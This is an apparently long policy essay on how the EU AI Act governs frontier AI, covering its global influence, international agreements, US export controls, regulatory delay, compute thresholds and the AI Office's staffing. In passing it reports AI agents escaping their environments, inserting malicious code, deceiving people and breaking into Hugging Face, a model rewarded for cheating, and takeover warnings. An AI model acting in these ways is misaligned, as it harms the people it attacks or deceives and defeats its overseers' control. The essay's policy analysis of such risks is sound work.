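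Developers can also easily release a model on different dates in different markets. Under the Code, the developer must finish its full assessment before it puts Tern on the EU market. The developer could start selling Tern in America in May, finish the assessment in June and start selling in Europe in July. Americans would then be using Tern before the developer had finished the tests that might show it was dangerous.

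The test results apply more readily outside Europe. If a European test shows that Tern helps beginners grow a virus, the developer learns that it will help them in Ohio as well. The Act also makes developers publish a summary of their training material, which anyone in the world can read. So the EU's rules probably affect what developers find out and disclose worldwide more than how they protect customers outside Europe.

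### How the 2022 forecast has fared

When Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not treat foundation models as high-risk. They still thought that developers would probably apply some EU requirements for such models worldwide. They added that this depended on whether the final law covered general-purpose AI and on whether compliance required early forking. The law now covers it. But the Code's duties mostly concern tests, documents and safeguards, which rarely force a developer to train a separate model. (Anderljung later helped to write the Code, so he has worked on both the forecast and the rules.)

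The leading American developers other than Meta have signed at least the Code's safety chapter. This fits the forecast, but it is weak evidence because a developer can sign and still treat Europeans differently. Several of them had also published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their current frameworks aren't evidence that the EU changed anything.

Researchers found better evidence for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count in which 58% of popular websites gave Americans the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. In a similar study of frontier AI, researchers would look for practices that developers began because of the Code and now follow in countries that do not require them. This part of the forecast is plausible but will remain unconfirmed until someone finds several such practices.

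### What other governments have copied

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which EU rules can enter other countries' laws:

- A government uses the EU's law as a ready-made blueprint.
- The EU wins support for its approach in international bodies, such as those that write technical standards.
- Companies that already follow EU rules lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs.
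- The EU makes trade or market access depend on similar rules.

They thought the blueprint was most likely to appeal to smaller countries that have no large AI companies to oppose it. They thought California could plausibly borrow from the EU, since it had already done so for data protection, but that the US federal government was much less likely to.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, looks much like the EU's. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its highest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, so paying the fine could cost a company less than complying.

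California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models, which differ from the EU's in important ways:

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with the same two thresholds |
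| What they must disclose | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; summary of training material to the public | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, both public | Safety framework, public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
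| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Tern needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so it falls under the EU's strictest duties but under neither American law. California's rules would apply only if its developer used more than three times as much computing power. The penalties differ even more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

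California is stricter than the Code in one respect, because it makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Under the Code, developers send the full framework to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Publication lets journalists and competitors check whether a developer is following its framework without waiting for an official to act.

The clearest case of borrowing is New York's from California. Governor Kathy Hochul said when she signed the RAISE Act that it built on California's framework, and New York then changed its thresholds to match. The evidence of borrowing between the EU and California is mainly that their rules are similar. Both require developers to write a framework for managing severe risks, but both may have taken the idea from companies, which were already writing such frameworks voluntarily.

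Siegmann and Anderljung warned that it is hard to distinguish governments that copy the EU from governments that respond to the same problem. California did pass a law with similar elements, as they predicted, but this does not show that the EU's rules were the cause. They also expected that if enough states adopted such rules, companies might lobby for a federal law. Amodei's call for legislation loosely fits this pattern, although his reason is the danger of AI that improves itself rather than the inconvenience of differing state laws.

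Even copying the EU's rules faithfully may achieve little. More than a dozen countries adopted the EU's 1985 rules on liability for defective products, but those rules led to few significant lawsuits even in the EU.

### The push for a global agreement

Waiting for other countries to adopt the EU's approach one at a time is slow, and those with the leading developers have the most reason to refuse. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected that the EU could not set a comprehensive international standard by itself. European leaders have since tried to negotiate one with other countries.

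In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for a UN dialogue on AI, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. In the EU's statement (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), the Commission official Roberto Viola offered to share Europe's experience with regulation and to learn from others, but he did not ask anyone to adopt the AI Act.

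The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more demanding statement on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

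Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The Finnish list from the day before has 20 countries, with two signatures from Finland. It includes only eight of the EU's 27 members, although von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

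The United States and China, the two governments with the most direct power over the leading developers, have not signed the statement. It is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and does not define the thresholds at which states would meet. A company's tests are mandatory only if some authority can punish it for skipping them, and for now most signatories have no such authority.

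Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the US to enforce the laws they already have, with billions in fines or prison for company heads. He has a good point that enforcement can come first, because the EU does not need a treaty to evaluate a model under the AI Act. But European enforcement can do little about a model that a developer trains and uses only in America, so it cannot replace an agreement. Virkkunen promised on 29 September that the Commission would keep pressing for international rules despite American opposition while applying the EU's own, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության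 կանոնների վրա* (2026).

France, which had not signed the September statement, launched its own, the Paris call, in November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and independent third-party evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

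The American companies thereby accepted the principle of public oversight, which is the core of the EU's approach. But they did not accept the EU's rules as a global standard, because each national authority may recognise a different one. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative. If governments agree on a common standard, the Commission may not be the one to write it.

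Countries have agreed more readily to texts that ask less of them. After the Paris summit of February 2025, more than 60 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed a declaration that only acknowledged the need for cooperation on AI governance. The United States and Britain still declined to sign, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). But Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

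The EU renewed its own push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that voter surveys linked the result partly to worries about AI and data centres, and that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

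The elections probably help more with American law than with a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and two thirds of the Senate must consent to them. Trump can also veto ordinary bills, but Congress could still hold hearings or attach safety rules to a bill he wants to sign. A federal requirement to test frontier models would achieve much of what the EU wants without a treaty.

European governments do not fully agree on the aim either. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in the autumn that he wanted an international body modelled on the one that oversees nuclear technology, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. UA.News reported that when EU ministers discussed a pact on 1 December, France's minister wanted Europe to help shape safety rules, while Estonia's stressed propaganda and autonomous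 weapons. An agreement on weapons would need different members, inspectors and rules from one on commercial models.

### How the United States can limit the EU's influence

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the order covered even foreigners who worked for Anthropic. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts confirmed to parliament in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (2026) that Europeans had abruptly lost access because of a purely American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal.

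Aerdts added that all users lost access. If that includes Americans, the order affected far more people than it was meant to, perhaps because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign. If so, the rule spread because the product was hard to split, as in Bradford's theory, but it came from Washington. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter AI laws than the EU. Their forecast was about laws that protect the public, and they did not foresee that export controls could matter more.

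The EU's influence depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe and being allowed to. Under the AI Act, the Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company supply one. In its July 2026 cybersecurity plan, the Commission warned that Europe would remain a vulnerable user of AI systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

The cut quickly changed what European politicians asked for. Four days after the order, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) proposed that the Dutch government work with European partners to improve the conditions for building frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. At a conference in December, von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions as a reason to invest where Europe's dependence is most dangerous, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*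 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, promised at the conference to develop European computing capacity.

Washington can also press the EU through trade. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify as possible targets. In September 2026, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said the US would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that they could not beat China, Calea Europeană reported.

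Retaliation could easily cost Europe more than any fine brings in. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. An extra tariff of one percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same, more than eight times the highest fine on Tern's developer. European carmakers and their workers would pay much of this, although they have nothing to do with AI safety. The threats have not stopped the Commission altogether, since it fined Google €890 million in July 2026. But in each new case, it must now weigh a safer model against jobs in unrelated industries.

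### When a developer stays away

Developers can also withhold products without an order from Washington. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after it opened in most of the world. A year later, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both disputes mainly concerned personal data and came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They show that developers can realistically threaten to delay a release in the EU, even when they are unlikely to leave permanently.

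Tern's developer would lose €5 billion a year in sales if it left Europe for good, and about €830 million if it stayed away for two months. Meanwhile, European companies would complain that their American competitors had a better tool. But if a rival sold a comparable model, many customers would switch to it and might not return, so the threat to leave is strongest when one developer is clearly ahead.

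If a developer keeps its model out of the EU market, Europeans gain little protection from misuse. A criminal in another country can use Tern to attack a hospital in Lyon even if Tern isn't sold in France. The EU would still face much of the same danger, but would have lost most of its influence over the developer.

### Few frontier developers of its own

Sevenard and Cook think that Europe confuses the ability to make rules with the ability to shape the future. They blame Europe's lack of frontier developers on expensive energy, scarce computing power, low salaries and regulation. Their evidence shows that Europe is dependent, but not that it would be less dependent without the AI Act. Without rules for frontier models, Europe would still have had no say in the June order.

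The EU may judge the risks of frontier AI more fairly because it lacks large developers. The United States has more to lose from strict rules, because its frontier companies are worth trillions of dollars and it sees them as a means of competing with China. With less money at stake, European officials can give more weight to people who use AI or might be harmed by it.

But the EU is less impartial between companies than this suggests, because it wants Mistral to succeed. The more Europe invests in frontier companies, the more its interests will resemble those of the United States.

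European models would still make enforcement easier in one respect. If a hospital could switch from Tern to a European model that was nearly as good, the Commission could order Tern's withdrawal without leaving the hospital with no model, and developers would gain less by threatening to leave the EU. The European model would only have to be good enough for customers to manage with it for a few months.

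The EU can also gain leverage over developers if other countries that buy more AI than they build adopt its rules. By Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, these countries are the most likely to do so, and a developer could stop selling in almost any one of them. Suppose Tern's developer earns another €3 billion a year in Canada, Australia, Singapore and similar markets. If they all required the same tests as the EU, refusing the tests would put €8 billion of annual sales at risk instead of €5 billion, and the developer would still have to pay for them only once.

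## The objection that regulation is too slow

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce such rules until August 2026, more than five years later. This record is the most obvious evidence against premise 5, that a public authority can act in time.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book he co-edited in 2011. He said it arises because many laws treat technology as if it stood still and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting those laws.

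Legislating sooner is difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

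For frontier AI, the period when a technology is easy to control can be very short. Nobody fully knows what a new model can do when it is released, and if the developer lets people download it, nobody can take it back. The dilemma is milder for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

Legislators may be slow to pass a law or to update it, and officials may be slow to enforce it. The AI Act has suffered from all three, but to different degrees. Passing it and bringing it into operation took the longest:

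| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---:|
| Proposal to political deal | April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 months |
| Deal to entry into force | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 months |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months |
| Duties to enforcement powers | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 months |

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the common criticism that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise in late 2022. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned in August 2021 that the proposed AI Act did not address models with many uses, as did others. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested in November 2021 that such models might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Parliament proposed tiered duties in June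 2023.

Uuk concludes that the legislators adapted as the technology changed. He has an interest in this account because his employer gave one of the early warnings, but the dates support him. They also show that legislators knew about the gap for more than two years before they agreed how to close it, so disagreement seems to have delayed the rules more than ignorance did. France, for example, had pressed for separate rules in 2022 but was one of the three governments that opposed binding duties in November 2023.

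Legislators deliberately built in the final two years, giving developers a year to prepare and then making the Commission wait another year before it could enforce anything. They could have shortened both periods without writing the rest of the law any faster. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, although few of those models will still be near the frontier by then.

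How much a year matters depends on how fast AI improves. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a year brings three doublings:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the duties began, its successors could do eight-hour tasks by the time the Commission could enforce those duties.

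The four-month doubling time is uncertain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic has given about four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. Over a year, the faster rate produces a 17-fold increase and the slower one less than a fourfold increase. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its tasks are mostly technical, with a clear measure of success. The rate may also have changed since then. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR has since found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mainly because AI does more of the work.

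Being able to complete tasks eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous, and some rules stay useful as models improve. A duty to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons is as sensible for a strong model as for a weak one, but a rule that names a particular test or number goes out of date much faster.

### Why the computing threshold has become less reliable

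The most important number in the AI Act is the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which serves as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities". According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The capabilities needed to meet that definition increase as the best models improve, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

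The training-compute threshold was always a rough sign of capability, and Ansari (2026) gives three reasons in *Beyond Training* why it has become rougher. First, models can now gain ability after training by using more computing power on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many times. The threshold does not count the computing power used to run a model. Second, developers and customers can turn a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools and memory. Third, developers can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on an ordinary computer.

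Suppose a small company trains a model called Wren with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. In a single attempt, Wren has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain hospital's computers. A criminal lets it try 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The real figure would probably be lower, because many attempts would fail for the same reason. Repetition helps a lot here because the criminal can see immediately which attempt worked. It would help much less with growing a virus, where finding the correct answer among 50 might take months in a laboratory.

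New ways of training also weaken the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A company can also fine-tune a model that someone else has trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both as possible ways around computing thresholds, along with spreading a training run across reporting boundaries. It adds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report.

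These weaknesses do little to help the largest developers avoid regulation, because their best models almost certainly need far more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is more likely to miss an efficient model from a smaller company. It can also continue to cover older models after the frontier has moved past them. Ansari still considers such thresholds a useful first filter for models that need a closer look, but not enough to govern them.

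### The delay that companies wanted and the one they got

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop". Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the pause would have covered those duties as well as the rules for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. ASML, Airbus and Mistral signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and the German AI company Black Forest Labs also signed. Most of these companies mainly use AI, but the pause would have postponed Mistral's own duties.

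The companies had a reasonable complaint about the timetable, because the Code of Practice was late. An association of technology companies told the Commission in June that its members could not prepare without it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Code appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The EU's slowness hurt the companies it regulates, but less than it might have, because the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after the duties began.

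The Commission refused to delay the duties. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). In September 2025 the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, rejected a delay too, as CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves* reported. If the companies had got their two-year delay, the duties would have started in August 2027, more than a year after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Commission would have had no duties to enforce when it sent its requests for information in August 2026.

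The EU later postponed some of the AI Act's rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that most of those rules now begin in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

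One official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

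Frontier developers could manage without standards because they had the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft it in less than a year. This is good evidence that co-regulation can work out technical details faster than the usual European method, though not that the details are better.

Both people who want less regulation and people who want more dislike the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that Brussels has only gained time. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports the concern that high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates may escape the rules indefinitely unless someone changes them substantially. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives hiring software as an example. Companies therefore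 have a reason to launch their riskiest products early. The Act gives older general-purpose models no such permanent exemption.

The Omnibus also shows how fast the EU can amend the Act when it wants to. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was law eight months later. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X because its chatbot Grok had apparently made sexual images of people without their consent. Before the Omnibus passed, legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate such images, effective 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security reports.

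However, eight months is probably close to the minimum, because a deadline made this bill urgent and one of its main parts only changed dates. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP in 2025 that a substantial revision would take longer than changing dates. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

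### Slow enforcement

Voss is one of the sharpest critics of the Commission's pace, although he belongs to the same party as von der Leyen. After the summer's AI attacks, he told Politico that the Commission's whole way of working did not suit such rapid change. He also said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted, Uuk reports. Voss was one of the members who worked on the Act for the Parliament, according to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*, so he is hardly an opponent of the law. He also blames the Commission for neglecting AI liability since its term began.

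Voss had made a similar complaint in April 2023, before the Act existed, when Merkur quoted his warning that politics was too slow to keep up with AI research. But he also said that the EU had a major responsibility to regulate AI. So he has long believed that politics lags behind AI, but he has not concluded that governments should leave AI to the companies that build it.

The New York Times reached a harsher verdict on 27 September 2026. After more than 20 interviews, its reporters Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang found that AI had made the gap between technology and policy one of the widest ever. As Uuk summarises their article, the AI Act had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed its implementation, the EU had delayed important rules, and a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided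 whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so might hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

Most of these causes have little to do with the speed of AI. A government that fears for its companies would enforce slowly even if AI stopped advancing, and an understaffed office would be late with any kind of case. More money and firmer political backing could fix much of this without changing the law.

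Virkkunen rejects the idea that the Act is obsolete. At a conference soon after the article appeared, she called the Act a strong basis for dealing with the problems that AI agents cause, citing agents that had escaped from their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. The wording of the duties supports her, since "loss of control" covers swarms of agents, which hardly anyone had in mind in 2023. But duties that cover new risks can still come too late.

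The Commission sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers began, which is fast for any regulator. Its detailed questions about the attack on Hugging Face came 108 days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, almost long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. If the Commission opens proceedings in January 2027 and they last about 13 months, as its first cases against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act did, a fine would come in February 2028, about 19 months after the attack.

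OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. A late fine could still deter other developers, because deterrence depends on whether they expect to pay, but it could not stop a dangerous model in time. The Commission would have to restrict or withdraw the model, which it has the power to do without imposing a fine first.

### Rules that can change without a new law

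The legislators expected AI to outrun the Act, and they provided four ways to keep it current without amending it:

| Tool | What can change | Who must act or agree | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties stated as goals | What counts as good enough | Developers and the Commission, with the courts having the last word | In use since August 2025 |
| Revision of the Code | Detailed steps for meeting the duties | The Commission and the companies that sign | Code written once, apparently not revised |
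| Delegated act | The threshold and other signs of capability | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Threshold still 10²⁵ in September 2026 |
| Designation | The category of a single model | The Commission | No publicly known case below the threshold |

The Act requires "state-of-the-art" tests without naming any, so the duty becomes more demanding as researchers invent better tests, without a new vote. But the developer and the Commission may disagree about what counts as state of the art, and a court might not settle the matter for years.

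New drafters could revise the Code to add, for example, a deadline for telling officials when an agent escapes during training. Uuk calls the Code a way of updating expectations without reopening the law. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that signed the 2025 version could refuse to sign a stricter one. The Commission would then have to argue that the law's binding duties already required the stricter measures.

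In a delegated act, the Commission changes a technical part of a law by itself. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, but neither has to vote in favour. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold this way when technological advances, such as more efficient algorithms or chips, make it necessary.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that this does not settle how experts would choose a new number. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exclude Tern from the presumption, although it is one of the best models in the world. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would barely reach Wren and would also bring in many harmless models. A delegated act could help more by adding other signs of capability, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.

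The Commission can designate a model for the strictest category even if it is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Only one of the Act's several criteria for this decision is about computing power, so designation is the best remedy for a model like Wren, provided somebody notices how capable it is.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, because of the special kind of data it takes in and produces. The proposal is open to dispute, since a model that works only with proteins may not be general-purpose, and in that case the Commission could not designate it. But it shows why officials need a way to reach a model that falls below the compute threshold and may still be dangerous.

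So far the EU has relied on goals and the first version of the Code, and it seems not to have used the two tools that could correct the threshold. This may be harmless if the Commission has looked for dangerous smaller models and found none. But too few officials may have had time to look, in which case having tools for quick updating does not help much.

### Whether a late rule is worse than none

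An outdated rule can make developers spend months on a test that no longer finds problems, and can lead the public to trust a model because it passed. Whether such a rule is worse than none depends on how quickly it goes out of date and how often officials revise it.

In the worked example, the tests cost €200 million and prevented €500 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer releases one model a year and a rule fixes exactly which tests it must run. Each year, changes in the technology halve the harm that those tests prevent:

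| Year of the rule | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the tests | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | €500 million | €200 million | €300 million |
| 2 | €250 million | €200 million | €50 million |
| 3 | €125 million | €200 million | −€75 million |

Officials who revise this rule every year or two do more good than harm. If they leave it unchanged for many years, the losses outweigh the early gains. The halving is an assumption, but with any similar decline it is sensible to revise the rule on time or let it expire. Nothing in the table supports going without a rule in the first year.

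Developers can change their own policies faster than the EU can change a law, but they can also weaken them just as fast. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas the EU needed eight months and public votes to postpone its high-risk rules. Laws lag behind AI because they are slow to change, but this also makes them more credible commitments to the people who depend on them.

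Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to look hard for early signs of error. For frontier AI, this favours acting early with rules that are simple to revise. An unnecessary test wastes money until the EU abolishes it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. However, rules can also become hard to remove, because auditors earn money from them and large companies may like the burden they place on smaller rivals. Early rules should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless officials can show that they still work.

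A government that waits for a better law may still not have one when it needs it. The British government has hinted at an AI bill for some time but has not published a consultation, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused". If a serious accident persuaded Britain to legislate, it would have to start with the stage that took the EU 32 months, although an emergency might shorten it.

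Existing powers matter more when there is less time left. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Many experts would reject this extreme forecast. But if he is right, almost no law that a government starts writing now will take effect in time, so officials will have to use the powers they already have.

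Governments could also narrow the gap by slowing the technology. Von der Leyen told the Parliament in September that she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow less than threefold in a year instead of eightfold, which would give regulators more time. But somebody would first have to make the companies slow down.

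The research exemption in Article 2(8) is one of the parts of the AI Act that can change only through the full legislative process, so the Commission cannot remove it by a delegated act or through the Code. If the Commission wants to be sure it can act when a model escapes during testing, it should propose an amendment now rather than wait years for a court to interpret the exemption.

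## The objection that regulators know too little

Officials who act in time can still do more harm than good if they misunderstand what they regulate, so premise 5 also depends on how much they know. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that people who distrust profit-driven AI companies rarely explain why a government that lacks technical expertise, handles information poorly and reacts slowly would do better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz used the word "nirvana" for the mistake of comparing a real market with an ideal government instead of a real one.

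The warning is fair, but supporters of self-regulation can make the same mistake by comparing real officials with ideal developers. Real officials may lack the right information for three reasons:

- They don't have the knowledge to judge a model, even with all the evidence in front of them.
- They don't have access to evidence that they would understand.
- They get their information from people with an interest in what they conclude.

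Regulators' lack of expertise and their lack of access to information need separate remedies. Hiring experts doesn't give regulators access to a developer's files, and access is of little use to officials who can't interpret the files. Even officials with both can go wrong if developers choose which questions the officials ask.

### Knowledge that officials do not have

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a little of the necessary knowledge and much of it concerns local, passing circumstances. In one of his examples, a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and everyone who uses tin starts to save it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

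Frontier developers have plenty of local knowledge. An engineer may know that one training exercise rewards a model for cheating, or that a particular test is easy to pass by luck. An official in Brussels would not think to ask about either, and a single rule for all developers could not account for them. This is a strong reason for regulators to set goals, which let engineers use what they know, rather than require a fixed list of tests.

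Regulators' lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to let developers choose the goals as well. Hayek trusted local decisions because people can learn from prices what others need, but an engineer can't learn from any price how much a hospital would pay not to be attacked. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted rules on the use of poisons and recognised that a factory's smoke harms people other than its owner.

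Developers also have trouble collecting what their own staff know. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board, but the company's leaders knew nothing about it. The people who decide whether to release a model may therefore lack some of the same facts that officials lack. This reduces developers' advantage under Shavell's test of who knows more about a risk.

The AI Office is nevertheless short of experts. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Code's drafters expected the strictest duties to apply to 15 companies at most. With that many, the current safety team would have two or three people for each company, while METR has six at Anthropic alone.

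The office's contracts make recruitment harder. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that its technology specialists have to renew their contracts every year and can stay for at most six years. They may have to leave just when they are most useful. The leading AI companies also pay much more. The office began advertising for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had still not filled the post in April 2026.

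Britain has shown that a government can do better. Farrell reports that the UK AI Security Institute can offer technical experts double the regular civil service salary because it counts the cost as investment in research. It also has a faster process for approving recruits. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute published comprehensive tests of the model's hacking skills within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network on its own. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the danger and how to respond.

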